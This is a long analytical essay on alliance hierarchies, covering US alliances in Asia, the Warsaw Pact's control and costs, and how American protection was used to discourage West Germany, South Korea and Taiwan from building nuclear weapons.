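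After that, Rhee had less use for other allies. Taiwan offered him a defence treaty in late October 1953, only weeks after he had signed one with the United States. He declined because he thought it would have no practical effect, though he would have welcomed an alliance for attacking China. He also refused to admit Japan to any joint alliance, partly because of its colonial rule over Korea and partly because South Korean officials feared that the United States would leave their protection to Japan, which was close to what Eisenhower's administration had in mind.

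Taiwan's history counts against a simple explanation based on wartime memories. Taiwan had also suffered badly from Japanese aggression, yet Chiang wanted Japan in a joint alliance and tried to persuade Rhee to agree. American support for Taiwan was less certain, so Chiang needed other allies more. In 1961, when members of the new Kennedy administration hinted at better relations with Beijing, Taiwan repeatedly proposed a joint organisation under American command.

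This timing is the best evidence for Izumikawa, because neither control nor identity explains why a client's interest in its neighbours would rise when American support looks weaker. To support Cha against him, historians would need evidence that Washington discouraged its Asian clients from forming a defensive alliance they were otherwise ready to join. Cha shows that American officials were unenthusiastic about pacts proposed by Rhee, Chiang and the Philippine president Elpidio Quirino. But Rhee and Chiang wanted allies for an offensive, and Izumikawa agrees that this was the kind of alliance Washington wanted least. In July 1954 Eisenhower asked Rhee to normalise relations with Japan, which he would hardly have done if he wanted to keep his Asian clients apart.

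Izumikawa's case against Hemmer and Katzenstein is less complete. American leaders may have wanted an Asian pact without wanting to treat its members as they treated Europeans. When officials discussed Indochina in May 1954, Dulles said he would rather send a South Korean division than American ground troops if another division were needed. That attitude is compatible with seeing Asians as lesser partners. A better test would compare how much say the Americans meant to give Asian and European members over joint decisions, and examine whether officials privately justified any difference by citing recklessness, cost or race.

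Izumikawa explains most convincingly why the separate alliances lasted, while Cha better explains why Washington wrote such restrictive terms into two of them. They disagree mostly about whether the United States wanted separate alliances to gain control or found control easier once it had them.

### When the spokes connect

All these accounts imply that the bargain between a protector and one client depends on that client's relations with others. MacDonald (2017), in *Embedded authority*, builds a theory of hierarchy on this idea. He argues that authority between states depends less on written rules than on informal practices, and that a dominant state gains it from its position in a network of ties. One of his concepts is brokerage, which in network research means a position between parties with no direct link. The United States held that position for years between Japan and South Korea,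 which did not normalise relations until 1965. Another is access, the connections through which a dominant state can reach intermediaries and enlist them to share the work of governing.

This complicates Lake's picture of an exchange between two states, because a client might comply even if it doesn't value the protection, simply because the protector is its only route to everyone else. This also suggests that the protector's authority could shrink without any change in the treaty if clients began to deal with one another directly. Izumikawa cites Daniel Nexon's research on the Habsburg Empire, whose rulers governed through separate ties to their subject territories. When those territories formed ties among themselves, they became able to revolt.

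America's Asian allies have built many such ties, though few involve a promise to fight. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017) noted that Japan, Australia, South Korea, the Philippines and Thailand each had a defence treaty with the United States but none with one another. It also reported that they were cooperating more on security as they prepared for China's rise and for doubts about the American presence. At Camp David in August 2023, the leaders of Japan, South Korea and the United States pledged to consult one another about common threats. Japan has also signed agreements with Australia and the Philippines that make it easier for its troops to train in those countries and for their troops to train in Japan. The agreement with the Philippines took effect in September 2025. In August 2025, Australia chose a Japanese design for its new frigates.

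The allies have not moved at the same speed. *A hub-and-spokes "plus" model of US alliances in the Indo-Pacific*, which predates these agreements, placed Japan and Australia at the core of the system and described South Korea as an ally on a single issue, North Korea. In August 2026, Small Wars Journal's *From Hub-and-Spokes Alliances to Operational Coalition Warfare in Northeast Asia* still argued for replacing separate alliances with a coalition that could fight together. It credited the old system with preserving the allies' sovereignty, a much more favourable judgement than Cha's.

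The new ties could weaken American control if they gave the allies a real alternative, but so far they have mostly supplemented American protection. CNAS urged Washington to encourage them as a cheaper way to maintain security, and Izumikawa suggested threatening to reduce American commitments to make Japan and South Korea cooperate. If he is right that allies cooperate more when American commitments weaken, the spread of these ties is also a sign that the allies trust the United States less than they did. They may find it easier to refuse small requests from Washington when they can act together. On larger matters they still have little choice, since none of them can offer the others a nuclear deterrent, and Japan, South Korea and Australia all fly F-35 fighters that need American parts.

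## A bloc held by force: the Warsaw Pact

The Soviet Union also put its European clients into a single alliance. On 14 May 1955, days after West Germany joined NATO, it signed a treaty in Warsaw with Albania, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Poland and Romania. The Warsaw Pact lasted until 1991 and never fought NATO, but Soviet troops twice invaded a member country.

### Equality on paper, Soviet officers in command

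The treaty, reproduced in the Wilson Center's *Warsaw Pact Treaty* (1955), reads like an agreement among equals. If anyone attacked a member in Europe, each of the others would help "with all such means as it deems necessary", a promise about as loose as the American one to Japan. In Article 8, the members promise to respect one another's sovereignty and stay out of one another's internal affairs. Article 7 bars all of them, including the Soviet Union, from alliances that conflict with the treaty's aims. A member could leave after twenty years with a year's notice, almost the same terms as in NATO's treaty.

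*Warsaw Treaty Organization* (Sonnevend, 2011), an entry in an encyclopedia of international law, describes how the Pact's practice differed from its treaty. The Pact had a Political Consultative Committee, where party leaders met, and a joint military command based in Moscow. The treaty did not say how members would make decisions, which in law implied that all of them had to agree. In practice, the headquarters of the Soviet armed forces made the major decisions, and the committee met no more than 25 times in 36 years.

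Every commander-in-chief of the Pact was a Soviet officer and, according to the New World Encyclopedia's *Warsaw Pact*, also a first deputy defence minister of the Soviet Union. His deputies in the joint command were at first the other members' defence ministers, so a Polish minister, for example, served under a man who was not a full minister in his own government. In 1969 the members replaced these ministers with deputy ministers.

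The Soviet Union kept troops in East Germany, Poland and Hungary, and in Romania until 1958. The Pact gave it a legal reason to stay in Hungary and Romania. Under the peace treaties of 1947, it could keep troops in those two countries only to protect its supply lines to occupied Austria. On 15 May 1955, the day after the Pact's members signed their treaty, the occupying powers agreed to leave Austria.

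Moscow also had a hold over the people who governed its client states. Bunce (1985), in *The empire strikes back*, notes that it had created the ruling parties of Romania and East Germany and more or less recreated those of Poland and Hungary. Because these parties ran the economy as well as the state, a leader with Moscow's backing controlled jobs, investment and the police. Bunce describes this power, in the words of the Polish leader Władysław Gomułka, as "a reflected brilliance, a borrowed light". Even among client rulers, such leaders were extremely dependent on their protector, since few of them could have won a free election.

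### What Moscow punished

Poland and Hungary challenged Soviet control in October 1956. The Polish party prepared to make Gomułka its leader without Moscow's approval. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, flew to Warsaw while Soviet units moved towards the city. Gomułka convinced him that the party would stay in control and that Poland would stay in the Pact. Khrushchev then went home and let the party elect Gomułka, who sent home the Soviet marshal serving as Poland's defence minister and allowed most collective farms to break up.

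In Hungary the Communist party lost control. After a week of armed revolt, the prime minister, Imre Nagy, announced on 30 October 1956 that other parties could return to government. On 1 November he declared that Hungary would leave the Pact. Soviet forces attacked Budapest on 4 November. The fighting killed about 2,500 Hungarians, and the new government hanged Nagy in 1958.

Sonnevend treats the invasion as a response to Hungary's attempt to leave the pact, but the end of one-party rule is the more likely cause. Notes of the Soviet leadership's meetings, made public in the 1990s, show that on 31 October, the day before Nagy's declaration, it decided to invade.

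Albania left without a Soviet invasion. Its leader, Enver Hoxha, sided with China against the Soviet Union, which in 1961 cut off aid, withdrew its submarines from the Albanian coast and broke off diplomatic relations. Albania stopped taking part in the Pact. It formally left in 1968, seven years before the treaty allowed any member to leave, in protest at the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

Romania defied Moscow while staying in the Pact, and Moscow tolerated this. Romania refused to take sides against China, and in 1967 it opened diplomatic relations with West Germany before its allies were ready to. In 1968 its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, condemned the invasion of Czechoslovakia in front of a crowd in Bucharest.

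Czechoslovakia, by contrast, had promised loyalty. Alexander Dubček, who became party leader in January 1968, ended censorship and let people criticise the government, but he insisted that the party would keep leading and the country would stay in the Pact. On the night of 20 August, Soviet, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian troops invaded. Leonid Brezhnev, by then the Soviet leader, argued that a threat to socialism in one socialist country concerned all the others, which Western commentators named the Brezhnev doctrine. The 1955 treaty contains no such principle, and Sonnevend points out that neither invasion formally took place under the Pact. From 1970 on, members wrote a duty to protect socialism into many of their bilateral treaties.

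Strikes in Poland in 1980 led to the founding of Solidarity, an independent trade union that soon had about ten million members. Soviet leaders demanded a crackdown and held manoeuvres near the border. On 13 December 1981, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who led both the party and the government, declared martial law and had thousands of activists arrested. He later said he had done it to prevent a Soviet invasion. Minutes of a meeting in Moscow three days before the declaration suggest that none was coming, though Jaruzelski may not have known that. At the meeting, Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, argued against sending troops even if Solidarity took power.

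| Case | The party's monopoly on power | Membership of the Pact | What Moscow did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 1956 | Kept | Kept | Accepted a leader it had not chosen |
| Hungary, 1956 | Lost | Renounced | Invaded |
| Albania, 1961–68 | Kept | Renounced | Cut off aid and relations |
| Romania, 1960s | Kept | Kept, with open dissent | Tolerated it |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | In doubt | Kept | Invaded |
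| Poland, 1980–81 | In doubt | Kept | Pressed the Polish government to use force |

Moscow used force, or had a client government use it, whenever a ruling party seemed about to lose its monopoly on power. It punished governments much less severely if they opposed Soviet foreign policy but kept strict control at home. This makes sense if the parties were Moscow's main means of control. Hoxha and Ceaușescu still had good reason to fear the West even when they insulted the Soviet Union, while an elected Hungarian government might have changed sides.

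Geography probably also made Moscow more patient with Albania and Romania. Albania had no border with another member, and Romania had none with a NATO country, while Hungary and Czechoslovakia bordered the West. But location cannot explain why Khrushchev accepted Gomułka, since the supply lines to the Soviet army in East Germany ran through Poland.

### Why one superpower built an alliance and the other an informal empire

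Lake compared the two blocs in *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations* (1996). His theory starts from two costs that a protector faces. One is opportunism, which means that a partner exploits the arrangement or abandons it, for instance by changing sides in a crisis. The other is the cost of governing the partner, which includes garrisons, payments to local rulers and the effort of putting down resistance. As hierarchy increases, the expected cost of opportunism falls and the cost of governing rises. The protector should choose the arrangement for which the total,

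p × L + G,

is lowest, where p is the chance that the client defects, L is the loss if it does, and G is the cost of governing it.

The numbers below are invented, with L set at 40 throughout.

| Clients | Arrangement | Chance of defection | Expected loss | Cost of governing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Alliance | 10% | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Friendly | Informal empire | 2% | 0.8 | 10 | 10.8 |
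| Hostile | Alliance | 60% | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Hostile | Informal empire | 10% | 4 | 10 | 14 |

An informal empire would add 9 to the protector's cost of governing. With friendly clients, it would reduce the expected loss by only 3.2, so the protector does better with an alliance. With hostile clients, it would reduce the expected loss by 20, so the protector does better with an informal empire.

Lake uses this reasoning to explain why the United States chose alliances in Western Europe while the Soviet Union chose an informal empire in Eastern Europe. Most Western European governments feared the Soviet Union and had little reason to desert the United States, and controlling elected governments closely would have required substantial resources. Soviet leaders wanted a buffer against Germany, whose invasion had killed some 27 million Soviet people, and they could not expect freely elected neighbours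 to provide one. In Hungary's election of November 1945, for example, the communists won 17 per cent of the vote. The Soviet army already occupied most of the region, so imposing control required comparatively few resources.

The theory accounts well for the broad difference, but nobody can measure p, L and G separately, and anyone can decide after the fact that a protector that built an empire must have feared opportunism. Finland is harder to explain. It had fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944, so Moscow had as much reason to distrust it as to distrust Hungary. Yet in 1948 Moscow settled for a treaty that restricted Finland's foreign policy and left its democracy alone. Perhaps the Finns' record of resistance had led Moscow to expect them to be harder to govern. Moscow's own conduct may also have raised p elsewhere, since many Hungarians who might have accepted an arrangement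 like Finland's in 1945 had become much more hostile by 1956.

In this version of Lake's theory, the client's consent matters only because governing without it takes more resources. This version can therefore cover a bloc held together by force, which his later account of authority as an exchange cannot easily do.

### Bargaining inside the Pact

Force was only part of how the Pact worked. In *The Warsaw Pact Reconsidered* (2014), Crump argues that in the 1960s it became a body where members really did consult one another, and that the smaller ones used it to pursue their own interests and gain leverage over Moscow. Soviet leaders had not intended this. Crump used neglected records in Berlin, Bucharest and Rome, where the smaller members' perspective is easier to find than in Soviet accounts.

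The quarrel with China helped the smaller members, because Moscow now had a rival for the leadership of world communism and needed its allies' public support. In July 1963 Mongolia, which lies between the Soviet Union and China, applied to join. Admitting it would have turned a European alliance into one against China as well. The allies did not support the application, and in the end neither did the Soviet government. Romania also resisted plans for a standing committee of foreign ministers, which would have made it harder for Romania to act independently, and the Pact did not create one until 1976.

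These examples are good evidence against the older picture of the Pact as a mere instrument of Soviet policy. They are also consistent with the record of invasions, because they concern how the alliance was run and who could join it. Crump treats Dubček's reforms, known as the Prague Spring, as the limit of the smaller members' emancipation. This freedom went to party leaders, and some of them used it against their neighbours. Gomułka and the East German leader Walter Ulbricht pressed Moscow to act against Dubček because they feared his reforms would spread.

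### What control cost

At first Moscow profited from its clients. Bunce reports that after the war it took about as much capital from Eastern Europe as the United States gave Western Europe through the Marshall Plan. Under Stalin the region was close to an ideal empire for the Soviets because it was obedient, cheap to run and a barrier against the West. By the early 1980s the region had become an economic burden.

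In Bunce's account, the Soviet Union's control of its clients led it to support them economically. The ruling parties had no other patron and little popular support, so they turned to Moscow when living standards disappointed their people. They could argue that unrest in one country would spread to the next and perhaps into the Soviet Union, which gave governments that looked weaker more bargaining power. Moscow gave emergency aid to East Germany and Czechoslovakia in 1953 and to Hungary and Poland in 1956, and it paid for some of the rise in consumption that followed. This temporary help turned into permanent trade on terms that favoured the clients.

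The trade subsidy is the most disputed cost to the Soviet Union, which sold its clients oil and other raw materials for less than it could have earned in the West and bought poor-quality machinery and consumer goods in return. Michael Marrese and Jan Vanous estimated the Soviet loss in *Soviet Subsidization of Trade with Eastern Europe* (1983) and in a newspaper article, *Soviet Subsidies to Eastern Economies* (1982). Bunce reproduces their figures, which are in billions of current dollars.

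| Client | 1974 | 1978 | 1980 | Total, 1974–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | 2.0 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 19.9 |
| Czechoslovakia | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 11.9 |
| Bulgaria | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 11.1 |
| Poland | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| Hungary | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| Romania | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| All six | 6.3 | 5.8 | 21.7 | 61.0 |

Bunce also puts total Soviet aid to the region from 1971 to 1980 at about $134 billion, but that sum seems to include Eastern Europe's debt to Western banks. The Soviet part of her figures is about $82.5 billion in 1980 dollars, of which $79.5 billion was trade subsidies and the rest rouble credits.

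Even the smaller figure may be too high. The economist Paul Marer objected that Marrese and Vanous assumed the Soviet Union could have sold all the same goods to the West at world prices, that they used a questionable exchange rate, and that the data on what Eastern Europe sent back were patchy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union sells oil to a client for 10 roubles a barrel when the world price is $30. At $1.50 to the rouble, the client pays $15 and the subsidy is $15. At $2 to the rouble, the client pays $20 and the subsidy falls to $10. If selling that oil to the West would also have pushed the world price down to $27, the subsidy is $7.

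Economists also disagreed about why Moscow bore the loss. Marrese and Vanous thought it was paying for political and military loyalty. Their figures seem to fit this, since East Germany, on the front line, received the most and disobedient Romania almost nothing. But Romania had its own oil and bought much less Soviet energy, so there was less to subsidise. Brada (1985), in *Soviet subsidization of Eastern Europe*, asked whether economics explained the pattern better than politics. One economic explanation is that the bloc resembled a customs union, whose members trade behind a common barrier at their own prices. Raw materials were cheap within the bloc and manufactured goods expensive, so any country that mainly exported raw materials would lose, even if nobody intended a subsidy. If so, Eastern European countries should also have "subsidised" one another when they traded raw materials for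 machinery.

The bloc's pricing formula is evidence against reading the 1980 jump as a political decision. From the mid-1970s, Moscow charged its clients for oil at the average world price of the previous five years. If oil had cost $12, $13, $14, $14 and $22, they would pay $15 even if the world price had since reached $30. Most of the increase after 1978 was probably the delayed effect of world oil prices more than doubling. When world prices collapsed in 1986, the formula made Eastern Europeans pay more than the world price.

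Soviet treatment of Poland after Solidarity emerged is better evidence of a deliberate payment. In 1981 the Soviet Union sold Poland oil at half the price set by OPEC, the exporters' cartel, while its other clients paid 70 to 80 per cent of that price. It also lent Poland about $3.8 billion that year to cover its trade deficit. Moscow was spending heavily to keep a client government in power, though nobody knows how much of the whole subsidy had that purpose.

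The Soviet Union's clients contributed little to the common defence in return. Bunce estimates that Eastern Europe carried about 10 per cent of the bloc's military burden, while the Soviet Union spent 11 to 12 per cent of its own national product on defence. Soviet economic growth slowed to an average of 2.7 per cent a year in the second half of the 1970s. The clients were only one of several causes of the slowdown, but they made it harder for Soviet leaders to raise living standards at home.

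### The collapse of 1989 to 1991

In 1985 the members renewed the Pact for another twenty years, but within five years most of their governments had fallen. Chafetz (1991) attributes the change in Soviet policy to the arrival of Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet public's dissatisfaction with the Communist Party's performance, and the bloc's declining value to Moscow.

Lake's theory can accommodate the last of these. In the example with hostile clients, an informal empire was the better choice when governing them cost 10. If that cost rises to 35, the informal empire costs 39 in total and a looser alliance only 25, so the protector should switch to the alliance. The loss from a defection may have fallen too, since Soviet nuclear weapons made a buffer less important than it had been in 1945. But neither change was sudden, and Gorbachev's predecessors had faced much the same costs without giving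 up control, so his own beliefs must have mattered a good deal.

In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that every nation should be free to choose its own system, and said he would withdraw 50,000 troops from Eastern Europe. Solidarity won nearly every seat it could contest in Poland's election the following June and led a government from August. Its prime minister promised to stay in the Pact, as Dubček had, but this time no one invaded. By the end of 1989 the ruling parties had also lost their monopoly on power in East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Bulgaria and Romania. Soviet troops had left Romania in 1958, so its regime had depended much more on its own police than on them.

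The alliance outlasted these parties by less than two years. East Germany left on 3 October 1990, when it joined the Federal Republic. According to the Davis Center's *Collapse of a Military Alliance*, a discussion of the historian Mark Kramer's book on these years, Eastern European leaders increasingly sought looser ties and moved towards NATO, while Soviet officials tried to prevent outright dissolution. The remaining six members closed the military command at the end of March 1991 and signed the protocol ending the Pact in Prague on 1 July.

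### Contract or domination

In a draft paper, *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* (2011), Alexander Lanoszka disputes sorting protectors by whether they rely on consent or coercion, a division that would put the United States on one side and the Soviet Union on the other. A weak state may agree to a strong one's terms because it has no other choice, so its consent is hard to identify. A protector that uses force may also have real supporters. Lanoszka compares this with taxation, which every government backs with force, though many citizens pay willingly so long as others have to pay too.

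The Soviet bloc did have supporters. Bunce describes how rapid industrialisation gave many people secure jobs and a chance to rise, and protected the region from the Western slumps that had hurt it before the war. Poland's leaders also valued Soviet support for their western border, which West Germany did not accept until 1970. The contract view fits Moscow's relationship with the ruling parties reasonably well, since they received power and protection in exchange for obedience, but it fits Moscow's relationship with the populations badly. Lake seems to have recognised this problem. According to Lanoszka, Lake acknowledged in 2009 that his theory might not suit the Soviet satellites.

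Lanoszka would instead ask whether the protector dominates its clients, an idea taken from republican political theory, which defines freedom as not living at someone else's discretion. On this view, a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Similarly, a protector dominates its clients if it supervises their choices and can decide their status as it sees fit. States that choose to follow a leader may face its threats without being dominated in this sense.

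By this standard the Brezhnev doctrine was a declaration of domination. Dubček had kept every obligation in the treaty, but Moscow alone decided what counted as a threat to socialism. Romania was dominated too, because Ceaușescu was free only as long as Soviet leaders chose to tolerate him. Crump's evidence is consistent with this domination, because a client can bargain successfully for years with a protector that could still invade it.

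A defender of the contract view could reply that unused power is almost impossible to observe, so the test depends on guesses about what a protector would do if provoked. How protectors respond when clients try to leave provides some evidence. France expelled American forces in 1966 without having to fear an invasion, whereas Hungary's attempt to leave the Pact ended with Soviet tanks in Budapest. Once Moscow stopped using force, its clients left, and all its former Pact allies are now in NATO or, like East Germany, part of a NATO member. But not every American client counts as free under this test. The Dominicans had no more say over the landing of American troops in 1965 than the Czechs and Slovaks had over the invasion of their country in 1968.

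## Protection in return for giving up nuclear weapons

Both superpowers also tried to stop their clients from getting nuclear weapons. This is the closest precedent for exchanging protection for control of a technology, because the protector asked its client not to build the one weapon that could have made the client independent.

In the worked example of Morrow's trade-off, the client would concede at most 5.33 of its 8 units of autonomy for protection. If having its own bomb raised its security from 2 to 5, it would concede at most 1.33. The protector therefore has a selfish reason to oppose its client's bomb, apart from any fear of nuclear war. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and expelled American forces six years later. The client can make the same calculation, and may worry that once it has abandoned its nuclear programme, the protector will offer less protection and demand more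 autonomy in return.

West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan each took steps towards a bomb while under American protection, and each stopped short.

### West Germany

In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, as part of the settlement that restored its sovereignty. Two years later the New York Times reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to shrink the U.S. Army by a third. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) traces West Germany's interest in the bomb largely to this report. Adenauer wrote to Dulles that Europe was losing confidence in American reliability, and by December 1957 his government had joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons. Working abroad did not technically break the 1954 promise. De Gaulle cancelled the project in June 1958.

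West Germany did not try again, but it put off a broader promise for eleven years while its civil nuclear industry grew. By 1976 it had seven power reactors. It could also enrich uranium, concentrating the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocess spent reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Either process can supply the material for a bomb.

The United States first offered a share in its nuclear weapons. The Multilateral Force would have been a fleet of missile-carrying ships with crews from several NATO countries. Only West Germany supported it firmly, and President Johnson's administration had quietly dropped it by early 1965. West Germany later got a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which discusses nuclear policy but does not decide it.

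American economic pressure achieved little. The United States wanted West Germany to offset the dollars that American troops spent there, about $675 million in 1963, by buying American weapons. It hinted that the troops might otherwise leave. In the first year of a 1964 agreement, West Germany paid only $267 million of the agreed $1.14 billion.

In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) argues that threats of abandonment did work. Much of his case rests on a February 1968 conversation about the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told an envoy of Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger that a West Germany with its own bomb would tear the alliance apart and might well be destroyed itself.

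Lanoszka replies that the envoy seems not to have passed the threat on, and that Kiesinger never signed the treaty. Willy Brandt signed it on 28 November 1969, weeks after becoming chancellor, mainly because he wanted better relations with Eastern Europe. By then the Nixon administration had stopped pressing. West Germany had also won concessions, including a fixed term of 25 years and the right to have European inspectors apply the controls of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

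The timing supports Lanoszka's argument, but Gerzhoy is right that dependence limited West Germany's choices, and its leaders did not need Rostow to point this out. Kiesinger had admitted in 1966 that his country could not reject such a treaty, and Brandt warned that nobody would defend the country if it stayed out. In the 1990 treaty on reunification, the Germans repeated their promise to forgo nuclear weapons, and they still have none of their own.

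### Why a guarantee alone may fail

Gerzhoy counts 27 American clients during the Cold War, 12 of which explored or pursued nuclear weapons. Miller (2016) notes in *Article Review 50* that some of them had large American forces on their soil. Gerzhoy argues that a client wants a bomb as well as protection because it can never be certain that its protector will defend it. The protector has to threaten to leave if the client builds a bomb and promise to stay if it does not.

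As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose protection is worth 10 to the client if the protector keeps its promise and nothing otherwise. A bomb would be worth 6 if the client had to stand alone, and a weapons programme costs 1. Let p be the client's estimate of the chance that the protector will keep its promise.

If the protector only promises protection, a bomb adds 6(1 − p) in expected value, and the client will do without one only if that is less than 1. If the protector would leave a client that built a bomb, the client compares 6 − 1 = 5 with a bomb to 10p without one. If the protector would also cut off trade worth 3, the client compares 5 to 10p + 3.

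| What the protector does | The client gives up the bomb if p is above |
|---|---|
| Promises protection | 83% |
| Also threatens to leave if the client builds | 50% |
| Also threatens to cut off trade | 20% |

Lanoszka objects that a threat to leave makes the client trust its protector less. If the threat lowered p from 60 to 40 per cent, the client would build the bomb after all, unless it also stood to lose the trade. He concludes that a protector's best means of pressure is the client's economic and technological dependence. He also argues that clients judge a promise more by the number of American troops nearby than by the American nuclear weapons on their soil.

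### South Korea

South Korea is his strongest case. In 1970 Nixon decided to withdraw one of the two American infantry divisions there, which would cut troops from about 61,000 to 40,000, but the American nuclear weapons stayed. President Park Chung-hee had expected South Korea's contribution to the war in Vietnam to prevent the withdrawal. That August his government set up two defence agencies to look into nuclear weapons, and in 1972 it began a secret programme called Project 890. The government ordered the design of a reprocessing plant from a French company and arranged to import a heavy-water reactor from Canada. The National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part I* (2017) cites a secret report to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that Park had told his scientists to build bombs by 1977.

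The American embassy in Seoul reported South Korea's nuclear weapons programme in December 1974. President Ford's administration threatened to withhold loans for Kori 2, a planned nuclear power plant. The ambassador, Richard Sneider, told his British colleague that he had orders to warn President Park Chung Hee that the United States would also cut off all economic aid and remove its nuclear weapons from the country. Ford had assured Park that American troops would stay, and Kissinger advised against Pentagon plans to restructure them.

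The suppliers' cooperation made it easier for Washington to stop the programme. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* describes how the Canadian and French governments helped keep South Korea from getting the reprocessing plant. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* stresses that the United States first had to persuade an ally to give up a profitable export. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, which committed it to IAEA inspection. According to South Korean documents described in Yoon's *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (2008), Park dropped his plan in early 1976.

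The settlement soon came under strain. Jimmy Carter won the American presidency that November after promising to withdraw from South Korea, and in the same month Park told an adviser to expand the nuclear industry quietly. Carter wanted to warn Park that making nuclear weapons would end the security relationship, but the threat was weak because he already meant to remove all the ground troops. He eventually gave up the withdrawal. American pressure had ended the organised weapons programme within about two years of its discovery, but it did not prevent all later experiments. South Korean scientists separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000 without telling the IAEA, as their government admitted in 2004.

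### Taiwan

Taiwan began its weapons programme in 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test. Canada sold it a research reactor, which started up in 1973 and could produce at least 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. India used a reactor of the same model to make the plutonium for its 1974 test. Taiwan had only a small reprocessing laboratory and repeatedly tried to buy a plant in Europe.

In *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, Burr (2007) traces the American response through declassified cables. In September 1976 Washington demanded that Taiwan not reprocess spent fuel, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son, agreed. Within four months the State Department learned that Taiwan's nuclear research institute was in touch with a Dutch company about reprocessing technology. Early in 1977 an inspector found an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that no safeguards covered.

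In March 1977 the Carter administration demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor, hand over its plutonium, and place all present and future nuclear facilities under its agreement with the United States. It also told Taiwan to avoid any activity found, after consultation with Washington, to be useful for developing nuclear explosives. This gave the Americans a say over research as well as weapons. Taiwan complied, but in 1978 another American team found signs of secret enrichment work. Chiang, by then president, gave new assurances but complained that the Americans treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

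Taiwan's electricity industry depended on American reactors and fuel, and a 1978 law let the president stop nuclear exports to a country that broke its agreements. This threat mattered more as American protection ended. The United States recognised the government in Beijing in January 1979 and let its defence treaty with Taiwan lapse a year later. Yet when American inspectors returned in May 1979, they found the institute's staff highly cooperative. If Taiwan had given up the bomb only for the treaty, it would be expected to start again. But it still had other things to lose, including American arms sales and some hope of American help in a war.

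Some officials nevertheless tried to keep Taiwan within three to six months of a weapon, according to *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program* by Albright and Stricker. In January 1988 the institute's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, who had been informing the CIA, disappeared from Taiwan with his family. American officials then visited the institute and found a hot cell (a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material), which broke Taiwan's earlier promises. At Washington's insistence, Taiwan dismantled the hot cell and shut down the research reactor.

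In other work, Miller credits the threat of sanctions for Taiwan's nuclear restraint in the 1970s. Lanoszka gives more credit to American intelligence, because Taiwan returned to secret nuclear work even after the penalties were clear. Taiwan's history suggests that Washington needed both, since it could not punish work it had not detected.

### Do guarantees reduce proliferation?

Three cases are too few to show whether protection usually discourages states from seeking nuclear weapons. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a study of South Korea. They found that guarantees make states less inclined to seek nuclear weapons, an effect that was statistically significant but not necessarily large. According to Lanoszka's summary of his work, Dan Reiter found that stationing troops in a client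 state makes a guarantee more convincing and curbs proliferation.

Lanoszka also cites less favourable results. In one study, states with a nuclear-armed protector were about as likely as others to have a weapons programme, but less likely to take it further. Another study tested how well earlier findings held up and found only weak correlations between alliances and proliferation.

As with Lake's data on defence spending, the comparison is difficult because protection often goes to states in danger, which already have more reason to want nuclear weapons. In the following invented example, a guarantee of protection halves the chance that a state will seek them.

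| | With a guarantee | Without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened states | 24 of 80 seek a bomb (30%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Safe states | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All states | 25 of 100 (25%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Proliferation is more common among states with guarantees, but the guarantees may not be the cause. Researchers can compare states that face similar threats, although they cannot measure everything a government fears. Causation may also run the other way. Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that proliferation can strengthen a great power's commitments, so some clients may have obtained a firmer guarantee because they had started a programme.

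Errors in the data can make guarantees look more effective than they are. Gartzke and Kroenig describe measures that record whether a state explores, pursues, acquires or possesses nuclear weapons. Lanoszka complains that such datasets can include Indonesia because of its leaders' statements but miss West Germany, Italy and Japan. All three had American guarantees, so a dataset that omits them undercounts the protected states that were tempted to seek nuclear weapons.

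On balance, the evidence suggests that guarantees help, but it is too uncertain to show how much. It is consistent with Lanoszka's main conclusion that a protector can more easily keep a client from starting a nuclear programme than end a programme already under way.

### Reactors in return for inspection

The United States also offered civilian technology in return for restraint. In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers share the peaceful uses of atomic energy, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. The United States then signed agreements with dozens of countries, supplying research reactors and fuel to governments that promised to use them peacefully and accept inspection. South Korea and Taiwan got their first reactors this way.

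Current American nuclear cooperation agreements follow section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. A partner without nuclear weapons must keep safeguards on its nuclear material, use what it receives only for non-military purposes, and get American consent before enriching or reprocessing American-supplied material. From 1970, the NPT extended a similar exchange to almost every country.

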